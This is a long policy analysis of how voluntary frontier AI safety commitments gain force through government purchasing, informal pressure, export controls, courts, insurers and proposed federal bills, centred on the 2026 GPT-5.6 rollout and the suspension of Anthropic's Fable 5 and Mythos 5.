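| Visibility of a breach | High for emissions, because of compulsory reports | High to inspectors and other chief executives, low to the public | Low unless someone tests the supplier | Moderate for weak filters, low for conduct inside the company |
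| Shared damage from one firm's accident | Loss of public trust | Loss of trust and stricter rules for every plant | Probably loss of trust and stricter rules | Similar, though a careful rival could also gain customers |
| Regulator in reserve | The EPA for pollution law, but nobody behind the programme's codes | The NRC, which can shut a plant | US funding agencies, for federally funded buyers | The European Commission, and US states with narrower powers |

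Voluntary programmes work better with few members, because each can watch the others and knows that its own conduct affects the group. In a large industry, a firm can more easily leave the effort to others and still benefit from the industry's better reputation. *Policing pollution*, the Criminology Research Council's Australian study of Responsible Care, concluded that most firms' willingness to comply may depend on someone forcing the few free riders to comply too.

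Companies have a motive to cooperate when they share damage, but their response depends partly on what is damaged. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting their common reputation rather than the air or water, and a trade association can defend a reputation by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. By contrast, a fishing community that overfishes loses its own catch, so it gains nothing from only appearing careful.

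Self-policing without an active regulator has failed badly in other industries. The Deepwater Horizon commission gives two examples. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman ended four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies resisted regulation of toxic coal ash, then relied on a voluntary plan for managing it, and the EPA stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In both cases the government deferred to an industry plan before anyone had shown that it worked, though neither case proves that regulation would have prevented the loss.

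### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but they lack the protection from competition that nuclear utilities had. A utility was unlikely to lose customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its systems could reveal the training methods that give it an advantage. INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other companies would therefore be difficult to copy in AI.

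Independent evaluators could do the inspections instead, as METR's staff have begun to do at Anthropic. AI companies still have no equivalent of INPO's next step, which is to give a grade based on inside access and show it to every rival chief executive. Weak performers would face more pressure if the signatories of the September 2026 accord sent their audits to each other, as far as competition law allows, as well as to their own boards.

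A common grade for AI companies would also need updating much more often than one for nuclear plants. Plants change slowly enough for an inspection every two years to be useful, while AI companies release new models every few months. Another difference is that a regulator can shut down a reactor but not an open-weight model.

The design of Responsible Care is closer to that of current AI safety policies. In both, each company sets its own targets and assesses much of its own progress. Leading AI developers are few and famous, and journalists and researchers watch them far more closely than the public watched most chemical firms, so the comparison is too pessimistic in that respect. But failure would be harder to detect in AI. Without the emissions reports that the law already required from plants, researchers could not have shown that Responsible Care wasn't working. Outsiders have no yearly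 figure for how much an AI company's models have helped attackers, and a catastrophic attack may be so rare that a clean record proves little. A weak voluntary programme for AI could therefore last for years before anyone had the data to show that it was weak.

Of the three industries, gene synthesis is the closest match to AI for deliberate misuse. DNA suppliers and AI developers both have to judge customers' intentions from indirect clues, and a careful company's refusal achieves little if an attacker can go to a careless one. This also limits the value of publicity, because a public ranking of safeguards that helps people decide which developer to criticise also helps attackers choose which model to try.

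DNA suppliers, however, have an advantage over many AI developers because each order passes through a company that can withhold the DNA. The new US policy tries to preserve that control for benchtop DNA synthesis machines by requiring approval for each job. An AI developer can review requests in a similar way if it offers a model only through its own service, but not once it has published the weights.

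## How a voluntary programme becomes compulsory in practice

A voluntary programme can become compulsory in practice without a statute that regulates the developer. The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA binds laboratories because they want federal money. Frontier developers want federal money too, and the US government can attach safety conditions to what it buys from them. Officials can also ask for a favour that a company is afraid to refuse, and a court or an insurer can hold a developer to an industry standard that it never signed.

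### Three pathways through government purchasing

Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary testing framework, states that it does not require licensing. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that federal purchasing can make the framework compulsory anyway. The federal government is the biggest buyer, writes the rules for its own purchases and decides who may sell to it. The leading developers already supply it and want more of its business.

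In Tillipman's first pathway, Congress sets a condition on government purchases. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. It doesn't regulate private sales, but other large buyers began to ask for the same proof of accessibility, and vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain two versions. AI safeguards might not spread so easily. A government test before release covers every later customer, but a developer can turn a filter on or off for each customer, so it could sell agencies a model with strong safeguards and sell everyone else one with weaker safeguards.

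The second pathway is through formal executive rules. The president signs an order, the White House budget office (OMB) turns it into instructions for agencies, and the agencies write those instructions into their contracts, sometimes before the purchasing regulations have been updated. This has already happened with AI, though the order concerned political neutrality rather than safety. "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" led to an OMB memo, which agencies have turned into contract requirements.

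The third pathway is informal. An official buying an AI system can make participation in the testing framework a minimum condition or give extra marks for it. Suppose two bidders score 84 and 80 out of 100, and only the second has taken part. Ten extra marks would put the second bidder ahead by 90 to 84, and the first would lose the contract even though nobody had ordered it to join. Tillipman thinks extra marks are often more powerful than a minimum condition at first, because they change behaviour before anyone announces a mandate.

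In the compliance inequality, lost government business is another cost of breaking a rule. For the company in the worked example, an expected loss of $20 million in profit from federal sales would have the same deterrent effect as an expected fine of that amount. A developer with no sales to the government or its contractors would face no such pressure.

### One clause, from agency to model supplier

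The Energy Department's neutrality clause shows how a purchasing rule can affect companies beyond the direct contractor. Suppose the department hires a contractor to build an assistant for its staff, and the contractor rents a language model through a cloud company.

1. The department's contracting officer puts the clause in the contract. Department policy treats compliance as "material" to winning the contract and being paid, and a breach can end the contract.
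2. The contractor certifies that it complies. If it knowingly certifies something false, it risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which can cost it three times the government's loss. Calling compliance "material" makes such a suit easier to bring.
3. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, so the contractor writes it into its agreement with the cloud company.
4. The cloud company, in turn, demands the same commitment from the model's developer. The developer may never have signed a government contract, but it must comply or lose the customer.

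Even if no clause binds suppliers at every tier, a contractor worried about false certifications has reason to demand incident reports and help with audits from its suppliers. Contractors could pass on a requirement to take part in frontier testing in the same way. This is still a forecast, because Tillipman wrote in June 2026, before officials had finished the framework.

The government has already used its buying power as a punishment. When a contract dispute with Anthropic escalated early in 2026, the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and told the whole government to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but other developers had seen what a dispute with the government could lead to. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems one day after the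 government moved against Anthropic. A presidential memorandum issued in June also directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies, including firms that work only as subcontractors.

### The precedents in cloud computing and defence

FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, began as OMB guidance. It gave agencies a common security baseline so each one didn't have to repeat the whole analysis. Cloud companies soon needed FedRAMP approval in practice to sell to the government, and Congress later wrote the programme into law.

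The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification took longer. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Defence contractors lobbied against the certification, narrowed it and delayed it for years, but they rarely stopped selling to the Pentagon. A standard contract clause now enforces the certification when the Pentagon requires a particular security level for work involving such information.

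Most agencies could not judge a model's hacking ability themselves, so they have the same reason to rely on a central assessment. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support the platform through which agencies try out and adopt AI. The June order also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

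The comparison is limited, however, because FedRAMP approval means that a service has met a public baseline, whereas the "covered frontier model" label is only a warning about hacking skill, based on a classified threshold. A developer would therefore advertise that it took part in the process, which reveals little about its model's safety. Both precedents also took years to become binding, so only the informal pathway is likely to keep up with frontier models.

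### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-5.6

Officials can move much faster by asking. OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before its planned launch, and before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic on 12 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology then asked OpenAI to release the model only to government-approved partners.

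On 24 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. He warned the company not to go ahead without agreement from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The next day, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported.

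The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected limits this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), is milder, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that the government was notified rather than asked to approve them. But OpenAI objected to the process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

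OpenAI had tested the model and rated it below the "Critical" level for cyberattack in the company's safety policy. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produced building blocks of exploits, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI admitted that such tests can't cover every way of using a model, and cited that uncertainty as a reason to release the model in phases.

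CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said that the administration had approved the broad launch by 7 July. The launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that timing was entirely up to the companies.

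Altman said on the day of the launch that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He didn't name any of the changes, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). He approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the process to go more smoothly for the next model.

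### Was OpenAI coerced?

The sequence shows that officials can delay a major release without issuing an order. OpenAI publicly objected to the process but complied. The delay also had a commercial cost. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argues that developers have only a few months after a release before competition reduces their margins. If that period lasts four months, 13 days is about a tenth of it, though the 20 preview partners could already use the model and a rival facing the same delay would gain nothing.

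It is harder to show that OpenAI gave in to a threat. The timing suggests one, since the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's best models off the market. The head of that department also telephoned Altman. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and Mythos was one of the two models it had just restricted. OpenAI could have thought of export controls without anyone mentioning them.

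There are innocent explanations as well. OpenAI was already cooperating before the action against Anthropic, had its own doubts about what the tests missed, and wanted a say in the framework that officials were still designing. It called the limited preview the "strongest path" to a wide release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says that Anthropic could in theory have ignored a similar, earlier request from the White House, but that doing so risked worsening an already poor relationship with the administration.

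Outsiders can't settle the matter because neither side has published what officials said would happen if OpenAI refused. It would also help to know whether the "many changes" improved the filters or only affected who got access and when.

### Courts and insurers

A voluntary standard can also gain force in court after something goes wrong. In a negligence case, the injured party must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. One American test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. The filter in the first worked example, which cost $10 million and prevented $50 million in losses, would easily count as reasonable care. Wildeford notes that judges also consider what similar companies do. If those companies took the precaution, that helps to show that the developer could have afforded it.

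Causation is harder to prove. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the model's developer and shows that most other developers' filters would have blocked the request. The developer may reply that the criminal would have used another model, or that the crime, not the missing filter, was the real cause of the harm. The standard doesn't help the hospital answer either argument.

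Following a standard isn't a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Radios were not yet customary on tugs, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer that follows a weak industry code may therefore still lose in court, although it can cite the code in its defence.

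Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned clients in June that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". The federal framework's secrecy should slow this, because a hospital suing a developer could show that the developer had not joined, but not what the classified test would have required.

Insurers can apply pressure earlier, before anyone is hurt. If an insurer thinks a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $100 million claim, it must charge at least $2 million a year. If following a published standard would halve that chance, the insurer could cut the premium by $1 million, and the developer would save money by complying as long as the safeguards cost less than that. The insurer could also refuse to cover a company that ignores the standard. The nuclear industry's collective insurer already uses private inspection grades in this way. However,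 AI insurers have few past claims to estimate the odds from. Insurers also don't worry about losses above a policy's limit, and the losses from a biological attack would probably exceed any limit.

It is unclear whether any court or insurer has used a frontier safety standard in this way. California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and consumer law, so its outcome may not show whether courts would do so in negligence cases.

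Some proposals would go further and protect a developer from lawsuits if it followed an approved standard. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo call such safe harbours "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks are or which safeguards reliably reduce them. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that meets the standard still has a reason to fix a danger the standard missed, and a safe harbour would remove much of that reason.

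### Speed without criteria or appeal

| Route | Can outsiders read the standard? | How can a developer object? |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress on purchasing | Yes | By lobbying Congress, or suing over how an agency applies the act |
| Formal executive rule | Usually | By commenting on a draft, where there is one, or suing |
| Informal contract terms | Only the terms in the tender, not a classified test behind them | By challenging the tender or the award |
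| Request to hold back a model | No | By refusing and accepting the consequences |
| Negligence suit | Only after a court has ruled | By appealing |
| Insurance | Only if the insurer relies on a public standard | By finding another insurer |

The request to OpenAI was the quickest of these to take effect, and it gave the company the least protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. OpenAI's engineers could negotiate with the testers, but with no set requirement, they couldn't design a model in advance to win approval.

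Without published criteria, nobody can check that officials treat companies equally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its framework for industry. The order also does not define the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes one law firm's advice to companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen. Such a system favours firms with good connections, whether or not their safeguards are better. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the testers' independence.

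A right of appeal is the hardest protection to add to an informal system, because there may be no formal decision to appeal. Anthropic could ask a court to block the supply chain label because the government had formally decided to impose it. If the White House is right that it neither required nor granted permission for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had no decision to challenge. Developers are slightly better off when the government sets requirements through purchasing, because they can contest the terms of a tender, but Tillipman doubts that such a challenge would extend to the classified test.

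Some secrecy is justified, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. Tillipman proposes keeping only the threat details secret. CAISI would publish a common method and approve independent assessors, while the NSA would supply the classified material in a confidential annex. Developers would know what the government was measuring without seeing the test questions.

### Licensing in all but name

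The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". In its view, the export controls, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank offers the hypothetical example of the government secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts.

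Both the president's opponents and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation call the arrangement de facto licensing. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now regard his case-by-case interventions as worse than anything Biden proposed.

The administration responds that companies may decline and that the June order rules out compulsory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* supports part of this. It found the order so mild that it might not change what developers did, because most of the major ones had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. But it was written before the government acted against Anthropic and approached OpenAI. The order's text may well be as mild as CSIS thought, but officials have been more forceful in their dealings with developers.

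"Licensing" is a fair description of the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview if Altman's memo was accurate. The government approved customers one by one, and the wide launch waited until officials were satisfied. Calling it a lasting system is harder to justify, because the public evidence is mainly two episodes in one month and a framework that outsiders can't read.

Others still prefer voluntary testing to a statute. The James Madison Institute argued in May 2026 that the government doesn't need coercive powers, because developers were already giving CAISI their models before release. It feared that an administration with the power to block models could hold them "hostage for political concessions". The dispute with Anthropic makes that fear reasonable, and it is a serious objection to a badly written law. But even without such a law, an administration could seek the same concessions informally, and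 fewer people would know.

Speed and flexibility are better arguments for voluntary programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* says voluntary frameworks offer both, and that companies are less inclined to fight rules they helped write. But it treats these frameworks as a first stage, and warns that leaving them in place indefinitely could produce ten years of promises with no enforceable accountability.

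Large developers may also have a more self-interested reason to avoid a statute. Just Security suggests that a company confident of its access to the White House can gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive regulation. OpenAI's conduct only partly fits that account. It welcomed the June order, but an executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, and after its experience with GPT-5.6 it asked for a repeatable process. A developer that has had to negotiate a launch customer by customer has some reason to want clear written rules.

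## Who can stop the release of a model

When OpenAI negotiated over GPT-5.6, it knew that the government had just forced a rival's best models off the market. Congress has never passed a law for withdrawing AI models, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US and British governments, private organisations and the company itself spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and found no universal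 jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted within about 24 hours.

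At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to make either model available to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter didn't restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

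Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the controls until the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, and was publicly available again the next day.

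### What an "is informed" letter does

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule.

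These letters are quick because they skip most of the usual steps. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal sign-off. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler confirmed there had been no interagency review in Anthropic's case and said the law required none.

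The Commerce Department's letter was far broader than usual. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that risk reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skill gave the department some factual basis for the second ground, but it found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

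Export controls were also a poor fit for the danger because a jailbreak works as well for a domestic criminal as for a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied fully with the letter while every American attacker kept access to Fable.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model runs on a server and returns only text. Lawyers disagree about whether the company has exported anything.

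The government has a reasonable opening argument. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, as the export lawyer Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The rules also recognise a "deemed export", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department might also cite distillation, the practice of training a new model on another model's answers. If users can extract a model's abilities by asking enough questions, giving them access begins to look like releasing the technology. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities this way.

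The essay nonetheless argues that the theory stretches the rules considerably. A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Its rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a conversation with a model shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

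The department's past advice also weakens the case that it already has power over remote access. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which hold that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department this power and would be unnecessary if the department already had it.

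On balance, the objections are strong for ordinary users but weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees, because those who work directly with the weights probably do receive controlled technology. The government's legal case may therefore have been strongest for the smallest group the letter covered.

A court could have settled the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued in Washington to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may have no live dispute to decide, and the department may be free to use the same legal theory again.

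### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic said on 12 June that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. By 30 June it had tested this, and it reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

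If that is right, withdrawing Fable did not keep this help from attackers. The decision may still have been reasonable at the time, because a bypass that unlocks something trivial can be a sign that a worse one exists. Repeating the same few tasks on weaker models can't rule out a worse bypass. The thousands of hours of earlier testing are better evidence on whether one exists. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

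Officials have said much less about their reasons. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the matter with the White House. According to Axios, the administration says that Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

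The two sides may be describing different dangers. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the jailbreak enabled the model to find previously unknown flaws and write working exploit code, which would be much more serious than what Anthropic describes. Anthropic's account is more specific and names the models the company tested, but Anthropic also has the most to gain from being believed. Publishing Amazon's report with the dangerous parts removed, alongside CAISI's assessment, would probably resolve most of the disagreement.

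### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's second letter said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without elaborating. On 30 June Anthropic announced four commitments:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during the tests.
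- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard.

Breaking these commitments carries no legal penalty, and none of them lets the government block a release. But Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". At the July hearing, the Democratic congressman Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the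 path in the June executive order. His answer suggests that developers could be penalised for not following the voluntary testing framework.

Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Federal bills

Congress had not passed such a statute by early December 2026, although it had several proposals. The most developed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that they had released in June. That draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from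 Trahan's office lists company safety frameworks and independent verification organisations among the terms the draft defines.

Like California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish and follow a safety framework, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for it. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This would partly address the complaint that American law requires developers to be honest about safety but doesn't require them to make their models safe enough.

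The bill also closes two gaps in the California law. It counts help with a cyber weapon as a potential catastrophic risk even when a human directs the attack, and it would require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one had yet used them to cause harm. But the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so even the emergency powers would not apply to a small model with unusual hacking skill. Officials could raise the threshold but could not lower it to include such a model.

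The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests.

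In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar worked on a third plan. It would make companies responsible for designing safe products, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The plan would also let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. According to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, the talks were stuck by 29 September, the day President Trump signed the voluntary accord with technology executives.

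Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board, which he promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, then unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Finally, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web) describes its terms.

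In the table, a dash means no confirmed detail.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Access before release | Power to block | Court review | State law | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Companies, within Commerce Department minimums | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order | Bars state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | In House committees since 23 July |
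| Great American AI Act | Company frameworks, with independent verifiers | — | — | — | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June |
| Hawley-Blumenthal (S. 2938) | Energy Department designs the tests but sets no pass mark | Compulsory for the government | Only if the developer doesn't take part | No special provision | No override | In committee; sponsors sought a vote in September |
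| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Duty of care on developers | In dispute | Yes, extent undecided | Yes | Overrides state AI laws | Stalled by 29 September |
| AI Safety Board bill | — | — | — | — | — | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Cantwell framework | — | — | — | — | — | Unveiled in early October |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators need no licence | — | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Before any block | Overrides some state laws | Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws |

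State law may be the hardest point to settle. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to put government rather than companies in charge of binding standards, and to let states go further than Congress. The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from going further. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as those the bill is meant to override. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's consumer protection case against OpenAI could probably continue.

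These measures will be hard to pass. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" and that Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

### The June case under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act defines the power to stop a release in more detail than the other proposals. If it had been in force on 12 June, the case would have gone roughly as follows.

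1. Lutnick would have had to determine, at least provisionally, that Fable presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, the same scale as in California's law.
2. Anthropic would have received notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem before any order, unless Lutnick explained in writing that the danger was too urgent.
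3. A provisional order could have lasted 45 days at most, until 27 July. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request an expedited hearing, with a decision due within 30 days of the request. The secretary would have had to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.
4. To continue the restriction, Lutnick would have had to issue a final order with written findings, and publish it with any necessary redactions. The order would have lapsed after 90 days unless Lutnick renewed it on a new finding.
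5. Only then could Anthropic have asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order on the facts.

Anthropic would have been better off in most respects, because it would have known what the government believed and what the government would accept. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, Lutnick would have struggled to get past the first step.

But the bill would also have allowed the government to keep Fable unavailable for 45 days without a judge considering the evidence, compared with 18 days under the actual controls. During that time, Anthropic could have brought only a constitutional claim in court. The secretary could have chosen the official who conducted the expedited hearing, which would have made the hearing a weak check on the secretary.

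Anthropic's leaked draft would require the government to prove its case in court before it could stop a release. This protects developers well but is too slow, since an attacker may need only a weekend to do harm. A better rule would let an order take effect at once and require the government to defend it before a judge within about a week, in a closed hearing if the evidence is classified.

The FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent a repeat of June. It makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary could cite those grounds again and say that the exclusive procedure didn't apply. To prevent this, Congress would need to extend the clause to any order that takes a model away from the general public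 on safety or security grounds.

### What a fair stopping power needs

The government should state the standard before it needs to use it, so that developers can design for it. OpenAI could not do this with GPT-5.6. "No known jailbreak" would be useless as a standard, because developers can't yet prevent every jailbreak and no frontier model would pass. Anthropic made this fair objection on 12 June. The test should be how much serious harm a bypass makes possible, which the developers' draft severity scale is also meant to measure. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them as a formal control, so that all developers would at least have the same information.

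The next step should be to gather evidence, some of which is quick to get. A government laboratory could have run the tasks in Amazon's report on several older models to find out whether Fable gave attackers anything new. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, so a secretary can avoid the duty by not publishing any.

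How drastic a remedy should be depends on the alternatives. Suppose that shutting a model down costs its developer and users $20 million a day, and that if a reported jailbreak is as bad as feared, leaving the model up would cause expected damage of $500 million a day. Let *q* be the chance that the jailbreak is that bad. If the only alternative is to leave the model up, a shutdown is worthwhile when 500*q* > 20, or when *q* is above 4%.

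Suppose the developer could switch off only the model's help with cybersecurity, at a cost of $2 million a day, and prevent 90% of the damage. A full shutdown would prevent the remaining 10%, worth $50*q* million, for an extra $18 million a day. This would be worthwhile only if *q* were above 36%. If officials thought the report had a 10% chance of being right, they should restrict the model but leave it running.

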